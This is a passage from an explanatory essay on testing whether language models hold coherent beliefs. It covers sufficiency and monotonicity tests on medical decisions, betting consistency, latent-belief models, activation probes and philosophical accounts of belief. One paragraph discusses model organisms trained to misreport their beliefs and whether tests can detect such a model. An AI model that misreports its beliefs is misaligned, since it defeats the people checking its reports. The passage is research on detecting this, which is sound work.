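Yamin and colleagues use a more refined estimator that compares each case with its three nearest neighbours, but statisticians designed such methods for continuous measurements, and round numbers produce many exact ties. Isotonic regression produces even more, which may be why the estimates rose. The researchers say they kept each patient's repetitions together for the random forests, but don't say they did so for this estimator. Their confidence intervals are symmetrical around the estimates, so they reflect how much an estimate would vary from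 sample to sample but don't correct for any bias.

A *permutation test* would be a better way to decide whether a model fails. The examiner takes patients with similar stated probabilities and shuffles their true states among them, keeping each patient's five repetitions together. She then recalculates the estimate, and repeats this, say, a thousand times. The results show which values the estimator produces when the action carries no information about the true state beyond the stated probability. If the estimate from the real data is higher than almost all of these values, the model fails. Bias in the estimator matters much less in this test, because it affects the real and shuffled data in the same way.

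The researchers know the true risk for each description, so they could also make the test more sensitive by checking whether patients given the same stated probability but different actions have different average risks. This would test the same condition without the element of chance in who turns out to be ill, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the true states in the heart data.

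The random forest results are more reliable, though they may understate small failures because adding an input can itself make a forest's predictions worse. They give clear evidence that the stated probabilities are insufficient in eight of the 16 combinations: all four on heart disease, Llama on crying and diabetes, and GPT-5 at high reasoning on crying and fever.

### Whether choices follow the stated probability

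The models did better on the monotonicity test. The table gives γ, the smallest step between neighbouring bins under the most favourable weights, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Task | GPT-5 minimal | GPT-5 high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.104 (0.012 to 0.168) | 0.059 (0.000 to 0.160) | 0.192 (0.117 to 0.205) | 0.042 (0.005 to 0.068) |
| Crying | 0.050 (0.001 to 0.117) | 0.059 (0.003 to 0.120) | 0.097 (0.034 to 0.142) | 0.266 (0.217 to 0.317) |
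| Fever | 0.053 (0.000 to 0.082) | 0.103 (0.001 to 0.194) | 0.148 (0.078 to 0.175) | −0.011 (−0.018 to −0.005) |
| Diabetes | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.032) | 0.031 (0.000 to 0.049) | 0.010 (0.000 to 0.028) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.003) |

In nine combinations, the whole interval is above zero, so the choices moved in a consistent direction at every counted step. In six, the interval starts at zero, which Yamin and colleagues describe as consistent with weak monotonicity. Only one combination, Llama on fever, failed the test.

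With three actions and five bins, pure noise would produce a positive γ about one time in six, or fewer than three times in 16 on average. γ was positive 13 times, too often to be luck. On most tasks, the models' choices tend to follow their stated probabilities.

The six weak passes are less impressive. All six intervals have a lower limit of exactly 0.000, which would be a strange coincidence if γ could have been negative. More likely, the model hardly ever used one of its three actions, which prevents γ from being negative, as with the agent that never deferred. All four diabetes results are among these six.

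Llama's diabetes result shows that a weak pass can mean little. Its γ was zero, so no choice of weights made the index rise at every step that counts. Yet its decisions reduced the squared error by 30%, the largest reduction in the study, so Llama clearly used information about who had diabetes that its stated probabilities left out. Random variation is unlikely to explain the reduction, because Llama's repeated answers about the same patient had a standard deviation of only 0.04.

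The single failure is also weak evidence. Each bin holds about 200 cases, so a γ of −0.011 amounts to a reversal of about two cases, less than half of one patient's five repetitions. A higher γ also doesn't mean a model is better. Llama's 0.266 on crying is the highest in the table, but a value above 0.25 is possible only when the program leaves out a step between identical bins. Llama's average γ is higher than GPT-5's at either setting, although Llama's stated probabilities leave out much more.

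### Betting against a stated probability

The medical study doesn't specify what a correct or incorrect decision is worth. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models update their beliefs coherently and act on them. It reports that models place bets that go against their stated beliefs.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents. By the model's own probability, selling the contract would lose 10 cents on average. Risk aversion could explain why the model refused to bet, but not why it made a risky bet with an expected loss. Treating the price as evidence wouldn't explain the sale either. It might move the model's probability from 0.7 towards 0.6, but it would give the model no reason to go below 0.6.

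Even a model that always acts on its current belief can be expected to make some bets in the wrong direction, because that belief may differ between conversations. If the model's probability averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.08, as large as the variation in some of the heart disease reports, it would fall below 0.6 in about 11% of conversations, and selling a contract priced at 60 cents would then be the right choice. At a price of 65 cents, selling would be right in about 27% of conversations. A count of inconsistent bets therefore means little unless the examiner also considers how much the model's probabilities vary and how far they are from the prices.

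Betting can expose a distortion that the medical tests miss. An examiner who assumes that the agent wants to win can reject an agent that always bets against the probability it states. But the experiments in which promised outcomes did not improve models' writing suggest that this assumption is doubtful for language models.

### Newer models

All the models in the medical study date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Nobody appears to have repeated both tests on newer models using their stated probabilities. The closest study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, includes GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V3.2 among its nine models, but it tests beliefs estimated from many answers instead of the probabilities the models state.

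Smolin and Wilder avoid some of the statistical problems in the medical study. They asked each question once per case and resampled whole cases when calculating confidence intervals. But their measure averages absolute differences, so it can't be negative, and chance differences between small groups increase it. They had only about 100 test cases per task, so the true violations of the condition they tested may be even smaller than their estimates.

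Newer models may also give steadier answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when researchers ask the same question several times. However, the study uses questions where ambiguity or indifference couldn't explain a contradiction, and a question about a borderline patient's risk leaves much more room for variation.

The same study found frequent contradictions in *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw so they can study it. This complicates an obvious check of the two tests, which is to train a model to misreport its beliefs and see whether it fails them. If this narrow training also makes the model contradict itself on unrelated subjects, it might fail for that reason, and the experiment wouldn't show whether the tests can detect a model that misreports its beliefs but is otherwise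 coherent.

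## Does one belief explain answers to different questions?

The medical tests compare one stated probability with one kind of decision. If an agent has a belief about whether a patient is ill, that belief should also explain how the agent bets on the diagnosis, whether it recommends a scan, and what probability it states when someone rewords the question. Asking about the same fact in several ways is therefore a harder test.

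### Prizes should not change probabilities

The earlier agent was indifferent between a $100 bet on illness and a wheel that pays $100 on 40% of spins, so it assigned illness a probability of 0.4. If the examiner replaces the $100 with $10 or a holiday in both, the agent should still be indifferent between the bet and a wheel that wins on 40% of spins. Economists call this condition *prize independence*, meaning that a belief about a state should not change when the payoffs do.

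Savage's method of ranking events by likelihood relies on the same idea, which *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) calls outcome independence. Aumann and Francis Anscombe built it into a definition of subjective probability in 1963, eight years before Aumann's letter to Savage. They defined the probability of an uncertain event by comparing it with known chances, such as those of the wheel. If the matching wheel changed with the prize, the definition would give the same event several probabilities. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) states their theorem that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one probability distribution.

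In *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?*, Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame (2022) tested the condition in experiments and found that a large fraction of their subjects violated it. They conclude that these subjects do not have subjective probabilities.

That conclusion depends on Anscombe and Aumann's definition, because a person with a fixed belief can fail the test if a prize is worth more to them in one state than in another. The man in Aumann's letter thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving, but he finds a $100 bet on her survival only as attractive as the same bet on a wheel that wins on 80% of spins. If he valued the prize equally whether or not she survived, the matching wheel would win on 50% of spins.

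### Rewording the request for a probability

A researcher can ask a language model for a probability directly, without using prizes to measure it, and still check whether the answer changes with the stakes. In their validation study, Yamin and colleagues asked for each patient's probability of disease twice. They began the second prompt by telling the model that they would score its estimate by its squared distance from the true outcome. An agent that cares about this score does best by reporting its belief, so if its ordinary answer was already its belief, it should give the same answer again.

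The table shows the typical (root mean square) difference between the two answers, averaged over the four medical tasks. It also shows how much the answers varied when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Variation across repeats | Difference when the prompt names a scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 high | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5 minimal | 0.110 | 0.108 |
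| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Only Llama's answers changed by much more with rewording than they varied anyway. If anything, this comparison overstates the effect of wording, because two answers that each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.09 will typically differ by 0.09 × √2, or about 0.13, even if the wording has no effect. The figures for GPT-5 at high reasoning are puzzling, because the difference between two independent answers should not be smaller than the variation in one of them. The two columns may measure variation slightly differently.

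Llama's average combines very different results from different tasks. On heart disease, its answers to the ordinary prompt had a standard deviation of 0.16, so noise alone could produce a difference of about 0.23, close to the observed 0.24. On diabetes, the standard deviation was only 0.04, yet naming the scoring rule changed its answers by 0.25. Llama therefore gave two steady but very different sets of probabilities for the same diabetes patients, and they can't both be its belief. Diabetes is also the task where its decisions revealed the most information missing from its stated probabilities.

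Stating the consequences of a wrong diagnosis comes closer to changing the prize. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and then hears that missing it would be a disaster. She should become more willing to diagnose the disease, but her estimate should stay at 20%. If she says 40% to be on the safe side, she has confused how likely the disease is with how bad it would be to miss it.

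Yamin and colleagues told the models the penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral, then asked for the probability of disease. The answers typically differed from those given without the penalties by 0.11 for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 0.14 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.22 for Llama. Noise could explain the differences for GPT-5, but probably not all of the differences for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama.

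In three of the four set-ups, the models' ordinary answers explained the decisions they made when shown the costs better than the answers they gave with the costs included. When the researchers used the answers given with costs instead of the ordinary ones, knowing the true diagnosis improved their predictions of the model's action by an extra 11 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 8 for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 2.5 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. For Llama, the improvement was about 1 point smaller. Reminding a model of the stakes therefore seems a poor way to get a probability that explains its choices.

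### Fitting the costs of errors

An examiner who is willing to treat the stated probabilities as beliefs can also estimate what the agent wants. Yamin and colleagues describe the agent by three costs, c_FP for a false positive, c_FN for a false negative and c_D for deferring. If the stated probability of disease is p, the expected losses are

L(diagnose) = (1 − p) × c_FP

L(rule out) = p × c_FN

L(defer) = c_D

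The method assumes that the agent follows the softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−L). It then searches for the costs that make the agent's actual decisions most probable.

Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because an agent with costs twice as large and twice as much noise in its choices would behave the same way. The first agent in the opening example has costs of 4 for a false alarm, 20 for a missed disease and 3 for a deferral, so its ratios relative to a false alarm are 5 for a missed disease and 0.75 for a deferral.

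The ratios depend on how accurately the model states its probabilities. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers per patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks address random errors, but they would not detect a model that consistently reported the square of its belief. As the earlier example showed, that could make a true ratio of 5 appear to be 42.

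The fitted costs matched the models' decisions more often than the costs the models themselves described. The table shows the share of decisions matched for each model, and adds the costs the models described for a particular patient.

| Model | Costs described for the task | Costs described for the patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 minimal | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5 high | 58% | 58% | 75% |
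| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The models tended to overstate how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. For Llama, however, the severity values that researchers fitted to its decisions explained those decisions hardly better than the values it stated. Llama may have described itself fairly well, or its decisions may not fit any fixed set of values well.

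A high match can also be weak evidence of coherent beliefs. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of GPT-5's decisions at minimal reasoning, while its self-described costs matched none. The fitted costs probably matched so well because the model almost always deferred. Setting the cost of deferring close to zero can explain any model that always defers, whatever its probabilities.

### Telling a model its own probability

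If a model already believes a patient has a 30% risk, telling it that the risk is 30% should not change its decision. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding to the decision prompt the probability the model had stated in a separate conversation. The models became more decisive, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. The best-fitting penalties now matched 85% of Llama's decisions and all of GPT-5's at high reasoning effort.

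One explanation is that the model did not have the number in mind when it first decided, and another is that it took the number as new evidence. The prompt calls the probability an estimate without attributing it to the model, so a model might reasonably defer less once somebody else appears to have assessed the patient. The near-perfect consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that sees a probability in the prompt only has to compare it with a cutoff.

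The researchers then tested whether beliefs and losses can change separately. In some prompts they gave the models specific losses to use, and in others the true probability of disease. They measured how much each prompt reduced the total loss from the models' decisions, which they calculated from the true diagnoses and the losses they wanted the models to adopt. They compared these reductions with predictions from a simulated agent that always picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

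| Added to the prompt | What the prediction assumes | Correlation with the actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The model adopts the requested costs and keeps its stated probabilities | 0.56 |
| Costs | The model adopts the costs fitted to its new decisions and keeps its stated probabilities | 0.91 |
| True probabilities | The model adopts the true probabilities and keeps its old fitted costs | −0.26 |
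| True probabilities | The model adopts the true probabilities and the costs fitted to its new decisions | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 measures a real forecast, since the researchers could calculate the prediction before running the new prompts. It suggests that separating beliefs from costs helps identify where a cost instruction will be most useful. The models often followed such instructions badly. Their fitted costs usually moved in the requested direction, but some moved too little, some moved too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 at high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move away from it.

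The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it appears because the prediction uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose effect it predicts. It does show that researchers who know how much a model's costs changed can describe its new behaviour without assuming that its beliefs changed too.

Supplying the true probabilities, by contrast, produced a slightly negative third correlation. It should have been strongly positive if only the models' beliefs had changed. The patients and models that better beliefs should have helped most therefore did not improve the most. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the costs of errors and deferrals were also allowed to change, though this prediction again uses the new decisions. A developer who improves a model's forecasts therefore can't count on it to treat errors and deferrals as it did before.

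### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

These results might mean that the models have no stable belief, or that each answer imperfectly reflects one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder test the second possibility. They represent the model's belief about each case as a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, and test whether z can predict all of the model's answers about that case.

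The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, models judged whether patients in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

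The models answered 16 questions about each case, reasoning before each answer. Three questions asked how likely the fact was, once as a number, once on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 were decisions that came with instructions, in sets of three that should lead to the same choice:

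- Screen if the probability of disease is at least 1/(r + 1).
- Treat a missed disease as r times as costly as an unnecessary screening.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

To see why these are equivalent, let p be the probability of disease. The bet has an expected gain of pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With the costs, the expected cost is pr for skipping the screening and 1 − p for screening, so screening is better when p is above the same cutoff. The researchers used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, so the cutoffs were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

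### How the hidden number produces the answers

The model of the answers has to be simple, because one number can encode almost anything if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. The first digit after the decimal point could determine one answer, the second digit another, and so on. Smolin and Wilder therefore assume that a higher z always makes a "yes" more likely:

ln[Pr(yes to question j) / Pr(no to question j)] = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln[z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0

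The number βⱼ sets how sharply the answer depends on z, and αⱼ sets the cutoff, the value of z at which the two answers are equally likely. For example, if βⱼ is 3 and αⱼ is 4.16, the cutoff is 0.2. The probability of a yes answer is then 8% when z is 0.1 and 95% when z is 0.4.

The numerical probability follows a beta distribution with average z:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This puts z on the same scale as the stated probabilities. The reports vary less as φ increases. For example, when z is 0.4 and φ is 23, their standard deviation is 0.1. A similar formula covers the two multiple-choice questions about likelihood.

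The researchers also assume that the 16 answers are independent once z is fixed, so z must account for everything the answers have in common. This resembles the sufficiency condition, except that the agent's other answers take the place of the true state. The requirement that βⱼ be positive is the monotonicity condition for two actions.

They fitted the formulas for each language model on about 80% of the cases, using some of these to decide when to stop fitting. For the remaining 100 or so, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. As a simplified example, suppose z can only be 0.1 or 0.4, each equally likely, and the model says yes to the question above. The probability that z is 0.4 rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.08), or about 92%. The chance of a yes to another question with the same α and β is then about 88%.

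### Strong and weak models

The researchers predicted the 13 decisions from the three judgements of likelihood, then the judgements from the decisions. They measured accuracy by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. A weak model's chance of saying yes still rose with z, but gradually and noisily, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite cutoff.

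The researchers tried adding a second hidden number, which could have represented something like caution, and replacing the simple formula with more flexible curves. They tested both changes on all 27 combinations of nine models and three domains, and neither noticeably improved the predictions.

Good predictions show that a model's answers fit a common scale, as they would if they came from one belief, but answers from separate internal states could do the same. Suppose two competent doctors who have never met each answer half of the questions about the same patients. One number per patient, estimated from the first doctor's answers, would predict the second doctor's answers fairly well, because both doctors respond to the same symptoms.

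A harder test is whether what the researchers learn from some questions carries over to others. For this, they used a single rule for all the decisions that came with instructions:

ln[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α + β × (ln[z / (1 − z)] − ln[τ / (1 − τ)])

Here τ is the cutoff the instruction implies, and α and β are the same for every question. If α is zero, the model switches exactly at τ.

The researchers fitted this rule to decisions under two kinds of instruction, such as stated cutoffs and costs, and used it to predict decisions under the third, in this case bets. They also fitted it in two domains and tested it in the third, and then tested it on a new kind of instruction and a new domain together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 in all these tests, and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. These scores aren't directly comparable with the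 earlier ones because they cover only decisions that came with instructions. The predictions became less accurate when the researchers applied the rule to Werewolf and inferred z only from the judgements of likelihood. For weaker models, transferring the rule to new settings made the predictions significantly less accurate.

### The same belief on different scales

The fitted cutoffs show how a model's answers can seem to conflict even when it acts on one belief. Suppose a model has a z of 0.25 for a patient. It agrees to screen him when told to screen anyone with at least a 20% risk, but declines a bet at odds of 4 to 1, which is favourable at any risk above 20%. These answers conflict if taken literally, but a z of 0.25 explains both if the model always requires a z of at least 0.3 to accept such a bet.

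Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Risk aversion could explain some of the difference. In the strongest model they examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the cutoffs were close to the instructed ones and the wording had little effect.

This suggests that Llama could still have a belief about the patients in the medical study, even though its probabilities changed. If the scoring rule only stretched or compressed its reports, both sets of reports could reflect one underlying quantity. The size of the change isn't enough to show this, because the two sets would also have to rank the patients in nearly the same order.

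For the best models, the stated probability alone was almost as informative as all the other answers together. The researchers measured this by comparing how far each method's concordance was above 0.5. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would capture 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. This share exceeded 90% for the best models. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly worse summary of z, and z itself predicted what they did less well.

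### How much depends on the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers about a case depend on the reasoning that comes before them. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each generate five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. This gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had followed. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, differences between pieces of reasoning would contribute 0.07 and variation after the same reasoning another 0.07. (The two combine as squares, so they don't add up to 0.14.)

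In a second experiment, the researchers generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. They then predicted some answers using other answers, given after either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers given after different reasoning usually still helped predict the others, so a model's separate conversations have a good deal in common. But answers given after the same reasoning generally led to better predictions, sometimes much better.

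This partly answers the worry about the two doctors. If a model's answers agreed only because the symptoms were the same, it shouldn't matter which reasoning came before them. The reasoning produces something that affects several later answers, although this could be just a written conclusion that the model reads each time. The finding also raises the question of whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation.

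### Beliefs read from inside the model

All these methods infer a belief from what a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can look for the belief in them. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as the models played three games with hidden information.

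In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses between actions A and B against an opponent who chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The other two games are a version of poker with 20 numbered cards and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word that the others share. The researchers trained *linear probes*, which estimate a hidden fact from a weighted sum of the model's activations, and compared the estimates with the models' answers to questions.

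The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers used a cruder method without training. A model's stated probability can therefore leave out information that the model encodes internally. A probe might detect the clinic agent that encodes each patient's risk internally but states 0.3 for everyone and always defers. The sufficiency test can't detect this agent.

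Finding information in the activations does not prove that the model believes it, because the researchers chose the probe's weights to match the true answers. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt. The predictors came close to the probes' accuracy only for the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent has played each action so far. They did little better than chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which are harder to infer, so the model must have done some of the inference for those two.

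The models made poor use of this information. Suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always earns 3. If a probe estimates a 60% chance that the opponent will play A, then A earns 4.4 points on average, so it is the better choice. In about 95% of the repeated games, always choosing the better action based on the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama's choices covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play.

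The probes in this comparison estimated the opponent's strategy, the only fact that a simple count could nearly recover. The models also failed to make the best use of the probabilities they stated themselves, which is stronger evidence.

The comparison assumes that the models choose actions only to maximize points, but their choices suggest that the labels also matter. The models often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter rather than the action. An agent that gets some utility from answering "A" would behave this way, and the tests for an unknown utility function allow such a utility because it depends only on the action. This agent can lose points even if it acts on coherent beliefs.

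The researchers also altered the activations directly, pushing them towards a different belief about the opponent. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they would make against such an opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance. The probe may have found only part of what guides the model's choices, or the model may make little use of the belief.

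The weak link between belief and action may be partly due to the prompts. In the repeated games, the prompt told models to reply with only a single letter, while Smolin and Wilder let them reason first. The gap between belief and action is also smaller in newer models. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.4 mini's activations, so Sobotka and colleagues compared its choices with the beliefs it stated. The gap largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

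## When consistent behaviour counts as having beliefs

Smolin and Wilder can predict much of what a capable model does from one hidden number, and Sobotka and colleagues can read something similar from a model's activations. Whether either counts as a belief depends partly on how belief is defined, which philosophers dispute.

### Belief as good prediction

Daniel Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Philosophers call this view *interpretationism*. In the version Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to language models, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough (quoted by Smolin and Wilder).

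If interpretationists are right, tests of coherence are direct evidence about whether a model has beliefs, but passing them doesn't settle the question. A representation theorem shows that some belief fits the answers already collected. Interpretationists also require that belief to predict new answers better than a simpler description would. For example, if a model defers on every patient, an observer can predict its next decision perfectly by crediting it with a belief about each patient and a strong dislike of errors, but an observer who just notes that it always defers will predict it equally well. Wilder makes the more general point that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

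There is no agreed threshold for how consistent an agent's behaviour must be before the agent counts as having beliefs. Wilder imagines a spectrum from a completely disordered agent, whose responses in one situation don't help predict its responses in another, to a perfect Bayesian. Levine agrees that calculators and compilers don't have goals, but finds Dennett's approach increasingly useful for AI agents.

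### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists think that having a belief involves having an internal representation that carries information, according to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. For them, predicting an agent's behaviour well isn't enough to show that it has beliefs. In *Where is the Mind*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a model that brings up a personal detail the user mentioned earlier. An interpretationist might say that the model formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for a representation of that detail that plays a part in the model's processing.

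Interpretationists and representationalists can disagree about whether the same behaviour shows beliefs. Suppose an engineer records a coherent model's answers to every possible question about every patient and stores them in a table. A program that looks up the answers will pass every behavioural test that the model passes. An interpretationist has to credit the program with beliefs or add a condition that excludes it. A representationalist can deny that the program has beliefs, because it has a separate entry for each question and no state that stands for the patient's risk.

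Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: decoding the representation gives mostly true answers to settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: the decoded answers roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
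- Uniformity: the same decoding method works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way an agent relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

No condition is enough by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is too weak as well as accuracy, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this" follow much the same logical pattern as truth.

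A researcher can test for use by altering the representation and checking whether behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies all four conditions to language models. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well, and altering the activations reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data.

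Yamin and colleagues see their tests as a way to apply the use condition. But they ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the stated probability can't have caused the decision. At best, a pass suggests that both came from the same source. Altering a representation gives better evidence of causation, but outsiders can't do this with a model whose activations are private.

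Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they doubted that anyone could identify stable beliefs from behaviour alone. They noted that models did little long-term planning and couldn't receive payment for honest answers. The payment problem remains, but the planning concern has weakened since 2024. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours.

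### Whether to use the word

Some critics object to the word "belief" whatever the test results. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman asked in an August 2025 blog post when it makes sense to talk about language models having beliefs. Hullman (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, satirises the argument that tends to follow. An audience objects to the word "beliefs" in a talk about how models make medical decisions. The speaker suggests replacing it with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and runs out of time before reaching the results.

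In the comments, Hullman explained that the speaker was in a bind, because decision theorists conventionally call the probabilities an agent reports in a decision problem its beliefs, and she had never seen anyone object when the agent was idealised. She was not defending casual use of the word, and said of applying it to language models, "It's messy either way." One reader replied that using the word invites people to think of a model as a person. Another compared the research to John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines. Rust worked out what model of the problem would explain Zurcher's decisions, and a reader could follow the analysis without knowing that Zurcher was human.

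Calling a model's consistent behaviour a "belief" does not affect whether it passes a test, but it can affect what people infer from a pass. A doctor who hears that a model "believes" a patient's risk is 4% may assume it would act on that figure in any setting, even though the examiner has checked only one kind of decision.

Wilder argues that researchers can't avoid some standard of rationality. Without one, they can't specify how a belief should relate to a choice or a statement, and sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. People don't fully meet such standards either, so he treats a standard as something to measure an agent against, without expecting a perfect score. The examiner still has to choose a standard, and the usual one, expected utility with a single probability for each event, excludes some agents that seem reasonable.

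### Disliking unknown odds

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. No single probability for black explains which bets many people prefer on this urn. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory in 1989, *maxmin expected utility*, that does explain these preferences. In it, an agent considers a range of probabilities and values each option by its lowest expected utility across that range.

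Suppose the agent thinks there are between 10 and 50 black balls, and each bet pays $90. A bet on red is worth $30, and a bet on black is worth $10, because there might be only 10 black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth $60, and "red or yellow" is worth $40, because there might be only 10 yellow balls. Like many people, the agent prefers red to black but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and these choices aren't obviously foolish.

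This agent could easily fail a test of its beliefs. Suppose it has the same utilities as the first agent in the opening example and sees two patients. For one, whose condition doctors have studied closely, it puts the probability of disease at exactly 0.4. For the other, it thinks the probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, and it says 0.4 when an examiner insists on one number.

| Patient | Diagnose (worst case) | Rule out (worst case) | Defer | Choice |
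|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.4 | −2.4 | −8 | −3 | Diagnose |
| Probability between 0.2 and 0.6 | −3.2 | −12 | −3 | Defer |

An agent might state the same probability of illness for patients with unclear risks as for other patients, but treat the two groups differently. If the patients with unclear risks turn out to be ill more or less often than the others, the agent's actions reveal something that its stated probabilities leave out. It then fails the sufficiency test because it was asked for a single number.

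Prices can mislead an examiner in the same way. For the second patient, the agent would pay at most 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if he is ill, and at most 40 cents for one that pays $1 if he is well. These prices look incoherent because they add up to only 60 cents. But the agent would not sell the contracts for less than 60 and 80 cents respectively, so nobody can make a certain profit from it.

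Andrews acknowledges that some people might want an AI system to be cautious about unknown odds, and suggests testing against weaker theories such as maxmin expected utility. However, more patterns of behaviour fit a weaker theory, so passing the test is less informative.

### Options an agent can't rank

Standard theories also assume *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a patient has no preference between surgery and a long course of drugs. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to the surgery, such as one day less in hospital, would make her choose it. If she still has no preference even with that improvement, because the treatments differ in ways she can't weigh against each other, her preferences are incomplete.

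Elliott Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* began a dispute that centres on whether this is a mistake. Writers on AI safety had often said that certain theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy worse than another available strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argued that no such theorems exist.

The best-known candidate is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine presents as a coherence theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

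- Completeness.
- Transitivity, which rules out cycles.
- Continuity, which rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly.
- Independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating one of them.

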